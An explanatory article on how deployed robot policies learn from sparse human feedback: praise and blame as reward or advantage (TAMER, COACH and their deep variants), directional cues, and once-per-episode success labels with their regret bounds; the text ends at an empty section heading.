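# Learning control policies from sparse human feedback and counterfactual demonstrations during deployment

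## How a deployed policy learns from a person

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a robot or other system uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Engineers train policies in advance, from recordings of people or by trial and error, but the training never covers everything a robot will meet in use. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical but ordinary failure. A customer buys a factory-trained household robot and tells it, "get my mug". The robot crashes because the mug is glass, and it saw only ceramic and metal mugs in the factory.

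The customer would like to help but can hardly know how, because the crash looks the same whether the glass, the coffee table or the mug's position caused the policy to fail. Retraining the robot by trial and error would require an expert to define good behaviour in numbers. Guiding the robot by hand through many mug retrievals would work but would take up the customer's evenings. With less effort, the customer could say "that was wrong", take the controls just before the crash, or point out that glass makes no difference. A policy can learn something from any of these, but what it learns and how well it learns depend on the kind of feedback.

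### States, actions and what an action is worth

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn by trial and error from rewards. The definitions below follow OpenAI's introduction to the subject, *Part 1*, and Murphy's longer survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

A state, s, is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where the mug stands, what it is made of, and the angle of every joint in the robot's arm. The robot has only a partial observation of the state, such as camera images and joint readings, although papers often write s for both. An action, a, is a command to the motors, such as moving the wrist forward or closing the gripper. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the request for the mug to its delivery or the crash. The record of an episode's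 states and actions is called a trajectory or rollout.

A reward is a number that scores each step. For the mug robot, the simplest scheme gives 1 when the mug reaches the customer and 0 at every other step. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode, usually with a discount factor γ, a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the robot scores slightly higher if it delivers the mug sooner.

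The value function Q(s,a) is the return to expect, on average, if the robot takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. V(s) is the same expectation when the policy picks the first action too. Their difference is the advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose the robot reaches for the mug from the side half the time and from above the other half. It delivers the mug 80% of the time when it reaches from the side and 40% of the time when it reaches from above. Without discounting, the two Q values are 0.8 and 0.4, V is 0.6, and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action. If the robot learns to reach from the side every time, V rises to 0.8 and the advantage of the side reach drops to zero, even though that reach still succeeds 80% of the time. An advantage measures an action relative to a particular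 policy, so it goes out of date as that policy improves.

### The policies in question

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot actions. The VLA in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of robots that pool their experience, takes in one head-camera view, two wrist-camera views, the joint readings and an instruction. It outputs a chunk, which is a short sequence of upcoming movements for both arms. The robots record thirty frames a second, and no one can comment that often, so a person who praises or blames "an action" is in practice judging a stretch of motion.

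Pretraining gives these models breadth, but it has not solved the mug problem. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık cites Octo, which learned from hundreds of thousands of demonstrations, but says that specialising a generalist model to a new task still typically takes hundreds of good ones. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) reports that VLAs that do well within their training domains still fail to generalise to the variety of situations they meet in real use.

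### Copying, and learning from stored experience

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a policy. People perform the task while a computer records each state and the action the person took in it. Supervised learning then adjusts the policy π to make those actions likely, by maximising the average of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. This objective does not measure whether the task succeeded. The method treats every recorded action as correct, so the demonstrations need to be good. It also gives no guidance once the robot's small errors have led it to states the demonstrators never visited.

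Reinforcement learning can use lower-quality data. It stores each step in a replay buffer as a transition (s, a, r, s′), which records the state, action, reward and next state. On-policy methods can learn only from transitions that the current policy has just produced, while off-policy methods can learn from any source, including older versions of the policy, logs from another controller, and human demonstrations. This matters a lot for robots because every real attempt takes time and wears the hardware, and because one buffer can hold both a person's successes and the robot's failures.

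The standard example of an off-policy method is Q-learning. For each stored transition it makes the update

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′ and η sets the size of the step. The bracket compares the present estimate with a slightly better informed one: the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the best next move. Murphy works through a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 at the far end, γ = 0.9 and η = 1. After the first episode only the last move, the one into the goal, has a value, namely 1. After the second episode the move before it has the value 0.9, and after the third the first move has 0.81. A reward at the end thus seeps backwards, one move per episode in this tiny case. Practical methods hurry it along by looking several steps ahead and by reusing each stored transition many times.

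The maximum in the update is taken over actions that may not appear in the data. The estimate of Q for those actions is close to a guess, so the update tends to favour actions whose value is overestimated. A robot that keeps practising will try such an action and correct the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is fixed, so the error can persist. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or lower the estimated value of untested actions.

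A learned estimate of Q or V is called a critic. Critics also allow a compromise between the two approaches. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes weighted behaviour cloning, which multiplies each log π(a|s) by a weight w(s,a) so that the policy copies some recorded actions more strongly than others. If the weights come from estimated advantages, the policy still imitates, but it mostly imitates the better actions in its data. The weights can also come from people.

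### When the scene changes, and when the wish does

Peng and colleagues separate two kinds of distribution shift, which is a difference between what a policy encounters in training and what it encounters in use. In a state shift, the scene has changed. For example, the mug is now glass, the goal is orange instead of red, or a cat has wandered in. In a reward shift, the user wants something other than what the training rewarded. In their example, the robot learned at the factory to fetch apples when told to "get the fruit", but this user would be content with any fruit.

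Peng and colleagues call a feature task-irrelevant if changing it should not change the robot's behaviour, and task-relevant if it should. The glass mug's material could be either, depending on the user. One user regards it as a mug like any other, while another thinks of it as a cup and considers the material part of the request. A designer therefore cannot classify the material in advance, but the user can do so quickly if the question is put in a form they can answer.

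State shifts and reward shifts need opposite remedies. Under a pure state shift, the old behaviour is still right, and the policy needs to carry it over to the new scene. For example, the grip for a ceramic mug will work on a glass mug of much the same size and shape. A reward shift makes the old behaviour wrong, and further practice towards the old reward only entrenches it. A success-or-failure label does not distinguish the two cases, since a robot that smoothly delivers a glass cup to someone who wanted a mug gets the same "failure" as a robot that drives into the table.

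The division is useful but omits differences between robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* points out that two robots of the same model can differ in hardware and calibration, so the same command may not move them identically. A policy can then fail even when the scene and what the person wants are the same as in training.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

Papers on this subject use "sparse" in two senses. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), a system for steering robots, "sparse human input" means that the person intervenes only occasionally and the robot acts alone the rest of the time. In *Back on Track* (2026), "sparse outcome labels" mark each episode once, as completed or not completed. The second sense comes from the older term "sparse reward", which Murphy defines as a reward that is zero for almost all states and actions.

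Human feedback can be sparse because it is rare or because each signal carries little information. Someone who takes over a robot for ten seconds in an hour affects very few of its decisions, but at thirty frames a second those ten seconds provide 300 recorded actions, each usable as an example. Someone else may label every episode and still give the algorithm too little information. One task in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, takes two to three minutes, or 3,600 to 5,400 frames, and all of those frames share a single yes-or-no label. The algorithm then has to work out which moments determined the label, a problem called credit assignment. When signals are few but detailed, the difficulty is choosing the right moments for them and generalising from those moments. Both problems can arise together, for instance when a person labels one episode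 in ten.

When rewards are sparse, engineers sometimes add hand-written intermediate rewards. This practice is known as reward shaping, and it can backfire. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. A bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores how promising a state is, avoids this problem because the robot loses whatever it gained by approaching the mug when it retreats. Someone still has to write Φ, and for a household full of objects that nobody listed beforehand, this is not much easier than writing the reward.

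### What "deployment" usually means

In ordinary speech, a deployed robot is one doing its job for a customer. Household robots have barely reached that stage. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, writes that the humanoid NEO has impressive hands but still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Research papers use "deployed" more loosely, so readers have to check what each paper means by it.

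Peng and colleagues use a kitchen as their example, but they run their experiments with real human users in three simulated environments, one of them a two-dimensional navigation game. Liu and colleagues, who describe their subject as learning during deployment, use two simulated and two physical manipulation tasks. A person watches the robot throughout, and the researchers retrain the policy in rounds on data recorded from both the person and the robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses up to 96 physical robots, but on five fixed tabletop tasks, with operators who label each outcome and put the objects back. *DREAM* (2026) generates its training data in a simulated reconstruction of the robot's workspace. *Back on Track* leaves the policy unchanged during deployment and has a second, fallback policy take over briefly when a monitor detects a problem.

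Most of this work trains policies with staff present. The tasks are known, someone resets the scene after every attempt, and a failure wastes about a minute. In a home, a failure can break a mug, and nobody has the job of watching. The methods may well carry over, but an estimate of human effort from a staffed workstation includes work, such as resetting the scene, that customers would have to do themselves, and it often omits the consequences of a real mistake.

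### What the person gives

The table sets out five signals that a person can supply.

| Signal | What the person does | What the learner receives | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of an action | Watches the robot and marks its recent behaviour as good or bad | A score for a short stretch of behaviour, with no hint of what would have been better | Recognising good behaviour quickly; no ability to drive the robot |
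| Episode label | Checks how the attempt ended and records success or failure; in experiments, often resets the scene too | One bit for the whole trajectory | Knowing what counts as success |
| Correction | Monitors the robot, takes over when it goes wrong, steers it out of trouble and hands control back | Better actions in situations the policy itself got into, plus the moment of takeover | Remote control of the robot at short notice; sustained attention |
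| Full demonstration | Performs the whole task through the robot, from start to finish | A complete sequence of states and actions, unconnected with any attempt by the policy | Practised remote control |
| Counterfactual demonstration | Demonstrates the failed task once, then views a run in an edited scene where the policy acts as wanted, and says whether the edited feature matters | One demonstration, plus a verdict on a named feature | Enough control for one demonstration; after that, only knowledge of one's own wishes |

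The first two signals are evaluative, meaning they grade behaviour without supplying actions. Corrections and demonstrations both supply actions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a demonstration as an example of the best behaviour, given without reference to anything the robot has tried. A correction starts from a particular flawed attempt, and the person claims only that the amended version is better. An algorithm that copies corrections as if they were examples of the best behaviour therefore assumes more than the person meant.

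A correction also differs from an intervention. The intervention is the takeover, and the correction is whatever the person then does with the controls. Someone who only hits the emergency stop has intervened without correcting anything. The takeover may still be informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) argues that when and where people step in gives clues about the goal they have in mind.

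In the last signal, the policy rather than the person performs the counterfactual demonstration, in a scene that software has altered, such as one with a ceramic mug in place of the glass one. The person gives a single ordinary demonstration and answers a question such as "should it matter that the mug is glass?" If the answer is no, software can re-render the person's demonstration with mugs of many materials, and the policy trains on all of them.

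The kinds of feedback in the table differ most in how much skill they require. Almost anyone can say whether the mug arrived, but demonstrating the task or taking over from the robot takes more skill. People usually give demonstrations by teleoperation, controlling the robot's arms from a distance, and some now do this for a living. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026), profiles an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Takeovers are harder still, because the robot is already moving and in difficulty when the operator takes control. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, warns that human control can be poor, especially at the moment of takeover.

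Bıyık observes that feedback that is easy to give carries less information each time, so the robot may need much more of it. The same is true of preference comparisons, another common signal, in which the person has to watch two runs just to say which is better. Robot developers therefore tend to combine several kinds of feedback. Liu and colleagues begin with a small set of full demonstrations and add corrections in each round. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the policy learns first from demonstrations and then from corrections, after which the operators stop controlling the robots and only label episodes and tidy the table.

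## Judging single actions: human feedback as reward or as advantage

Suppose the customer stands beside the mug robot and says "good" or "bad" as it works, and software turns the words into +1 and −1. How a learning algorithm should use these numbers depends on what the customer means. "Good" could be a reward in the technical sense, a score for one step that the robot should try to accumulate. The customer could also be judging the action together with all its consequences, which is closer to a Q value. Or the customer could be comparing the action with what the robot usually does, in which case the number estimates an advantage.

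### Praise as reward

Treating praise as reward lets any reinforcement learning algorithm work unchanged, but it can reward a robot more for looping than for finishing the task. Suppose the customer gives +1 for each of three steps towards the table, −1 for each of two steps back, and +5 for the delivery, which ends the episode. A robot that goes straight to the mug and delivers it collects 8. A robot that keeps approaching and retreating nets +1 per loop, so it is ahead after nine loops. Without discounting, enough loops will outweigh any delivery bonus. The customer could prevent this by making praise and blame cancel around every possible loop, as the Φ bonus in reward shaping does, but it is hard to imagine anyone keeping track of this while watching a robot.

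Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested how people use feedback to teach. They asked 39 online participants to teach virtual dogs to reach a house by a path that skirts a garden. In each of 24 trials, participants saw a different dog make a single move and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers then added up each person's responses to six moves that form a loop, along the path and back through the garden to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and averaged +1.20, so a learner that maximises reward could keep gaining by repeating the loop. Most participants thought dogs take the future into account, since 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Seventeen participants rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 tended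 to reward any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house, which would let a learner collect reward just by moving back and forth. Only one person gave feedback suited to a learner that maximises reward.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such loops "positive circuits" and attribute them to a general bias towards praise. Of 46 people who had trained agents in two earlier experiments, 45 gave more praise than punishment in total, including eight whose agents played Tetris very badly. To test how this bias affects learning, Knox and Stone used models of 19 trainers' feedback as reward functions in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain the speed to climb out. They then varied the discount factor γ. At γ = 1, all 19 agents got the worst possible score, failing to reach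 the hilltop within the limit of 400 steps. Yet each collected more predicted praise than its counterpart at γ = 0, which counts only the immediate signal.

Those trainers had worked with a short-sighted learner, so they might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train an agent in a small maze with γ set between 0 and 1 during training. Success still fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one loop that an agent could gain reward by repeating forever.

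Part of the trouble is that the agent receives no more praise after the episode ends. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, made simple tasks continuous, so that an agent that reached the goal started again and counted the later praise too. Far-sighted agents then learned successfully from human reward. But the trouble returned when the agent updated its estimates mainly for states near its current one, a restriction they introduced with more complex problems in mind.

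### TAMER: predicting what the trainer will say

The alternative is never to add up future praise at all. A person who says "good" as the robot turns towards the kitchen does so because the mug is there, so the judgement already takes the consequences into account. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on this idea. They assume that the trainer has some internal function H(s,a), which gives the feedback for each action in each state. The agent learns an estimate of it, Ĥ, by ordinary supervised learning. At every time step the program does the following:

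1. It reads the feedback h that the trainer has given since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, it divides the credit among recent state-action pairs, because the trainer's reaction lags behind the event.
3. It compares h with the credit-weighted prediction and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error.
4. It observes the new state and takes the action with the highest Ĥ.

The credit for a past time step is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. If f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, the credit is the area under f over the interval that the step occupied. In Mountain Car the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed a delay anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, all values equally likely. The step in progress when the trainer presses the key, which began less than 0.15 seconds ago, gets no credit. The one before it overlaps the window for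 a quarter of the window's length and gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. With a linear model, whose prediction is a weighted sum of features φ(s,a), the update is

w ← w + η (h − w·φ̄) φ̄

where φ̄ is the average of the recent features, weighted by credit, and η is the step size.

TAMER needs no random exploration as long as the trainer knows the alternatives. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. If that action is bad, the trainer gives it negative feedback until its predicted feedback drops below that of another action, which the agent then tries.

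Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared 66 lines per game on average. A reinforcement learner that Knox and Stone cite for comparison peaked at about 50 lines after 120 games. The best methods of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but showed no learning in at least their first 100 games. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people did better than a conventional learner for the first five episodes and about equally well after that. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. Human judgement thus let these agents improve quickly at first, but only to a rather low level. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.

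### The same step, praised or scolded

TAMER works best if H stays fixed. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that H changes, because a trainer's standards probably rise as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this directly.

Their online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two episodes, a bad dog walked through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the alright dog's route. The researchers compared the feedback, given on a scale from −50 to +50, for the first step of that episode. This step was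 identical for everyone, so only the dog's history could explain a difference in feedback.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback on the same later step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and to punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The paper does not report how many people took part.

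MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the advantage function is a good model of human feedback, but their data support a weaker claim, that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour. If feedback were exactly an advantage, the step should score above zero for the bad dog, zero for the alright dog, whose behaviour had not changed, and below zero for the good dog. Instead, the alright dog got feedback at least as harsh as the good dog's, perhaps because people were punishing it for failing to improve. The dependence on past behaviour is still enough to cast doubt on a fixed H.

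A second experiment by Ho and colleagues had a similar result. Thirty-seven people trained a single dog over eight simulated days while its behaviour, which the researchers had scripted, improved. Praise for correct steps declined but stayed positive even after the dog had become flawless, when a true advantage would have been zero. On the last day the dog walked the loop through the garden, and 24 of the 37 still gave it net praise. The participants followed the dog's progress closely, and their ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with its scripted skill. This matters for any method that relies on comparisons with the current policy, because a trainer has to infer that policy from behaviour. However, the behaviour of a dog on a nine-square grid is much easier to interpret than that of a two-armed robot.

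### COACH: the person as critic

Many reinforcement learning algorithms, known as actor-critic methods, adjust a policy in proportion to an estimated advantage. They rest on a standard result, the policy gradient theorem: expected return rises if the policy's parameters θ move, on average, in the direction A(s,a) ∇log π(a|s). The gradient ∇log π(a|s) is the change in the parameters that makes action a more likely. Normally a learned critic supplies the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the person's feedback f in its place:

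θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a|s)

Here α sets the size of the step. Praise makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and f = 0 changes nothing. Like TAMER, COACH does not add up expected future praise, so it gives the robot no incentive to circle.

Treating feedback as an advantage fits several habits of good animal trainers. They stop praising an action once it is well learned, and an action's advantage drops to zero once the robot always takes it. They also praise a partial improvement and later discourage it, which is consistent because an advantage depends on what the robot currently does. Suppose three ways of reaching for the mug succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. The middle one has an advantage of about +0.3 while the robot nearly always uses the worst, and about −0.3 once it nearly always uses the best.

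If feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The dog experiments show that people's feedback only resembles an advantage, so this guarantee applies only to an ideal trainer.

On a real robot COACH also has to deal with delay. MacGlashan and colleagues apply each signal to the action taken six decisions earlier, or about 0.2 seconds at their robot's pace of one decision every 33 milliseconds. They also keep an eligibility trace, a running sum of recent gradients in which older ones count for less:

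e ← λe + ∇log π(a|s), then θ ← θ + α f e

The decay rate λ determines how far back in time feedback applies. Ordinary praise and blame used λ = 0.95, so a decision's share of the feedback halves in just under half a second. A stronger +4 signal used λ = 0.9999, for which halving takes nearly four minutes, so one press could reinforce a whole sequence of behaviour.

### What happens when the trainer falls silent

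Suppose a trainer says "good" ten times for the same correct action and then, because the action is now expected, says nothing. The original TAMER skips silent steps, since the trainer may have stopped watching. A later version, which Knox and Stone used in their maze experiment, updates at every step and so counts silence as 0. If the model averages the feedback for this action, ten silent steps would lower its rating from 1 to 0.5. If another, worse action had a rating of 0.6, a robot that always takes the top-rated action would switch to it after the seventh silent step, when the average falls to 10/17, or about 0.59. COACH multiplies its update by the feedback f, which is 0 when the trainer is silent, so silent steps don't change the policy.

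Even if TAMER skips silent steps, faint praise can make it abandon a correct action. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used TAMER to train it to stay still when it saw a pink ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay still with many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. The single reward was smaller than the feedback the model predicted for staying, so the update lowered that prediction below the one for moving. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

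They also trained the TurtleBot with each method on five behaviours, giving feedback through a game controller. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones, such as following the ball, but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. In the first, the robot had to alternate between the ball and the cylinder, but TAMER lost part of the ball behaviour while learning about the cylinder, and the robot drifted off course. In the second, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then reinforced the whole approach with the +4 signal, but TAMER cannot credit so long a stretch of behaviour. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used techniques that COACH supports, so the comparison helps explain TAMER's weakness but is a poorer guide to how well a customer would do with either method.

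COACH tolerates silence from the trainer, but as a result it learns nothing while the trainer is away. TAMER's model of the trainer can keep scoring actions after the trainer leaves. Neither method can distinguish a silent trainer who approves from one who has missed a mistake or is unsure.

### From hand-made features to camera images

Both methods originally used linear models with hand-made features, which later researchers replaced with neural networks that take in raw images. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, and six of the nine agents outscored their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images. Deep TAMER stores the feedback and trains on it repeatedly to get more out of each judgement. The experiment also showed a problem with fixed assumptions about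 feedback delay. Trainers waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the throw. A delay curve from the earlier work, which puts most of the credit within the last second, gave worse results than a flat window reaching back four seconds. TAMER has had other extensions, including *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) did the same for COACH and trained agents on Minecraft tasks in 10 to 15 minutes. Deep COACH also reuses stored feedback, although the theory treats feedback as a comparison with the current policy. The algorithm corrects for changes in how often the policy takes each stored action, but it does not adjust the feedback itself, which compared the action with an earlier policy. Praise for a partial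 improvement could therefore keep reinforcing it after the robot has learned something better.

### More answers than good and bad

Offering more feedback options can make silence less ambiguous. In *FRESH* (2020), Xiao, Clark and colleagues show a person recordings of an agent's recent attempts at a game, in slow motion if necessary, so reaction time is not a problem. The person marks actions and the situations they lead to as good or bad. They can also answer "not sure", or save time by choosing "skip" for the rest of a recording once they have said enough. The algorithm does not train on either answer, so a person's uncertainty never becomes a false label.

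FRESH trains a neural network to predict the human labels. The network has ten separate output branches for actions and ten for situations, each trained on a different random part of the data, and the system discards predictions on which the branches disagree too much. The remaining predictions become small bonuses added to the game's own score. Starting from 500 human labels, with more added during training, the agents averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21% above a human expert. In Skiing, starting from 5,000 labels, they matched the expert. But FRESH treats praise as reward, and its bonuses are never negative, so early in training the agent could again get stuck collecting bonuses in one place. The researchers had to add a penalty for steps on which the screen hardly changed.

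A person who can see that an action is wrong can often also see in which direction. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, use relative feedback such as "more to the left", which gives the direction of a better action but not the action itself. A network learns to predict the correction φ(s,a) for any state and action. The system then applies it repeatedly,

a ← a + φ(s,a)

until the action stops changing much or reaches a set limit. In training, the network guides a reinforcement learner's exploration in every second episode, so that the replay buffer fills up with more useful attempts. In deployment it can adjust the actions of a finished policy without retraining it. A cue like "more to the left" compares the action with a better one, not with the robot's habits, so it should also go out of date more slowly than praise.

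In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 cues cut the required training by about a third, and the same speed-up took five times as many good-or-bad labels. In a simulation of a four-legged robot walking to a goal, 350 to 500 cues were enough, compared with almost ten times as many good-or-bad labels. Full demonstrations needed only 50 to 100 labels there, probably because heading straight for the goal works well. Software generated the labels in these comparisons because collecting them from people for so many runs would have been impractical. The simulated critics did not react late or change their standards, and real good-or-bad feedback could be better or worse than theirs.

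Schiavi and colleagues also tested adaptation after training. When they rotated the walking robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 cues raised it to 82%. They used a similar number to teach it to pass obstacles on a preferred side, which it then did 96% of the time. The method failed in a building very unlike the training environment. The success rate there was 68% without cues, 65% when the system could turn each action by up to 60 degrees, and 61% with no limit. Collisions rose from 4% to 21% with no limit. Small cues suit a policy that is slightly off, but this one needed large changes of direction.

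In the final experiment, the researchers gave the feedback themselves, choosing between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". They collected 500 labels in under 40 minutes, trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a physical robot, which got through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. Each label took a little under five seconds on average, so ten times as many good-or-bad labels would take more than six hours at the same pace.

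## One judgement per episode: what a success label can teach

A person who judges whole attempts doesn't have to watch the robot throughout, as they would to judge single actions. They only need to check the result, such as whether the robot delivered a mug. Formally, the learner acts for H steps and then receives one number, or one yes-or-no answer, for all of them. It also records every state and action, but the feedback doesn't show which ones affected the result.

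### One bad step among twenty

Suppose the robot fetches the mug in 20 steps, exactly one of which is at fault, and the attempt fails. If the customer marks every step, the robot finds the fault after one episode. With only one yes-or-no label per episode, it has to experiment. Suppose it has a known good action for every step and can substitute these at any step. It repeats the routine with good actions in steps 1 to 10. If this attempt succeeds, the fault was in those ten steps; otherwise it is in the other ten. Halving the remaining steps each time leaves at most 10, 5, 3, 2 and then 1, so the search takes up to five episodes. No method can guarantee fewer, because four yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2⁴ = 16 cases, and the fault could be in any of 20 steps.

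For example, a robot might have two options at each of 20 steps, not know which is right, and succeed only if all 20 choices are right. There are about a million combinations, and every episode is labelled "failure" until the robot finds the right one, which takes half a million attempts on average. Marking each step right or wrong would identify the right choices in one episode. A total such as "13 of 20 right" would identify them in 20 episodes. The robot would make one attempt, then change one step at a time and check whether the total rises or falls. It would not need to test the last step, because it could work out that choice from the first total and the other 19 results. The two kinds of episode judgement, a total and a yes-or-no answer, therefore need separate treatment.

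### When the judgement is a total

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) assumes that each state-action pair has a hidden average reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1. The person's score for an episode is the sum of the rewards received, which vary randomly around those averages. The learner knows how often it visited each pair, so each episode gives it one noisy equation in the unknown averages.

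Take a task with three steps. Two slow moves and a grip score 2.5. One slow move, one fast move and a grip score 1.9. Three slow moves score 2.4. A slow move is therefore worth 0.8, a grip 0.9 and a fast move 0.2, although no score was for a single action. Real scores are noisy and no set of rewards fits them exactly, so the learner uses least squares:

r̂ = the r that minimises Σₖ (dₖ·r − Vₖ)² + λ‖r‖²

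Here dₖ counts the visits to each pair in episode k, Vₖ is the score, and the λ term keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when there is little data.

Least squares cannot separate the rewards of two actions that always occur together, so the learner has to vary its behaviour. Before each episode, Efroni and colleagues' algorithm adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where the data leave them uncertain. It also adds a bonus for state-action pairs it has rarely tried, because it still has to learn where those actions lead. Then it plans the best policy for the altered rewards. If the noise makes an untested action look good, the learner tries it and uses the result to correct the estimate.

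Theorists measure such algorithms by regret, the total reward that the learner gives up while learning, compared with using the best policy from the start:

R(K) = Σₖ [ V* − V(πₖ) ]

V* is the expected return of the best policy, and V(πₖ) is that of the policy used in episode k. If the best policy would deliver the mug 90% of the time, and the robot succeeds in 60% of its first 100 attempts and 80% of the next 100, its regret is 30 + 10 = 40 deliveries. Regret suits learning during deployment because every failure matters, including those that happen while the robot is still learning.

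With S states, A actions and K episodes, Efroni and colleagues prove that regret is very probably at most of the order of

S² A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √K

leaving out constants and logarithms. The √K means that the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The rest of the formula describes how the guarantee worsens with the size of the problem. Doubling the number of states, for example, quadruples it. The standard bound for a learner that receives every step's reward is H√(SAK) on the same scale, which is smaller by a factor of S^(3/2)A√H.

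Part of that gap comes from the method, not the feedback. Efroni and colleagues attribute a factor of √(SA) to the random noise, which they use because the more accurate alternative requires an intractable calculation before every episode. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) later proved a bound that grows only with S√A, even if an adversary chooses the losses.

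### When the judgement is yes or no

A customer is more likely to press "success" or "failure" than to add up hidden rewards. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assume that an attempt τ succeeds with probability

μ(w·φ(τ)), where μ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The features φ(τ) are a list of d numbers that describe the whole attempt, such as how far the mug ended up from the customer. The learner knows the features but not their weights w. The logistic function μ turns the weighted sum of the features, z, known as the log-odds, into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73% and 3 becomes 95%. Chatterji and colleagues also assume that the vector φ(τ) has length at most 1 and the vector w has length at most B, so z stays between −B and B.

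Before each episode, their algorithm does the following:

1. It fits w to all past labels by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.
2. It estimates where each action leads by counting past transitions.
3. It gives every possible trajectory an optimistic score. This is the predicted chance of success plus a bonus for features unlike those it has tried, capped at 1, plus a further bonus for each rarely tried action.
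4. It runs the policy with the highest expected optimistic score and records the label.

Optimism directs the robot's exploration. A trajectory can score highly because it is good or because the robot has little data about it. If the robot tries it and fails, the new label lowers the score.

Chatterji and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 states that after N episodes, regret is very probably at most of the order of

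[ H√((H+S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2)) ] √N + (H+S)HSA

The first two terms in the bracket come from learning where actions lead. The third comes from learning the weights, and it rises steeply with the number of features. The term after the bracket accounts for start-up and does not grow with N.

For a toy problem with 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 5 features and B = 3, the bracket comes to about 6,150. Regret can never exceed N, since each episode loses at most one success, and the bound only improves on that limit once N passes about 40 million. At a minute per attempt, that is about 75 years. The bound covers the worst case, and a real learner could do far better. Chatterji and colleagues show that the average loss goes to zero under their assumptions, but their bound is useless for estimating how long a customer would have to keep pressing a button.

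### Why near-certain labels teach little

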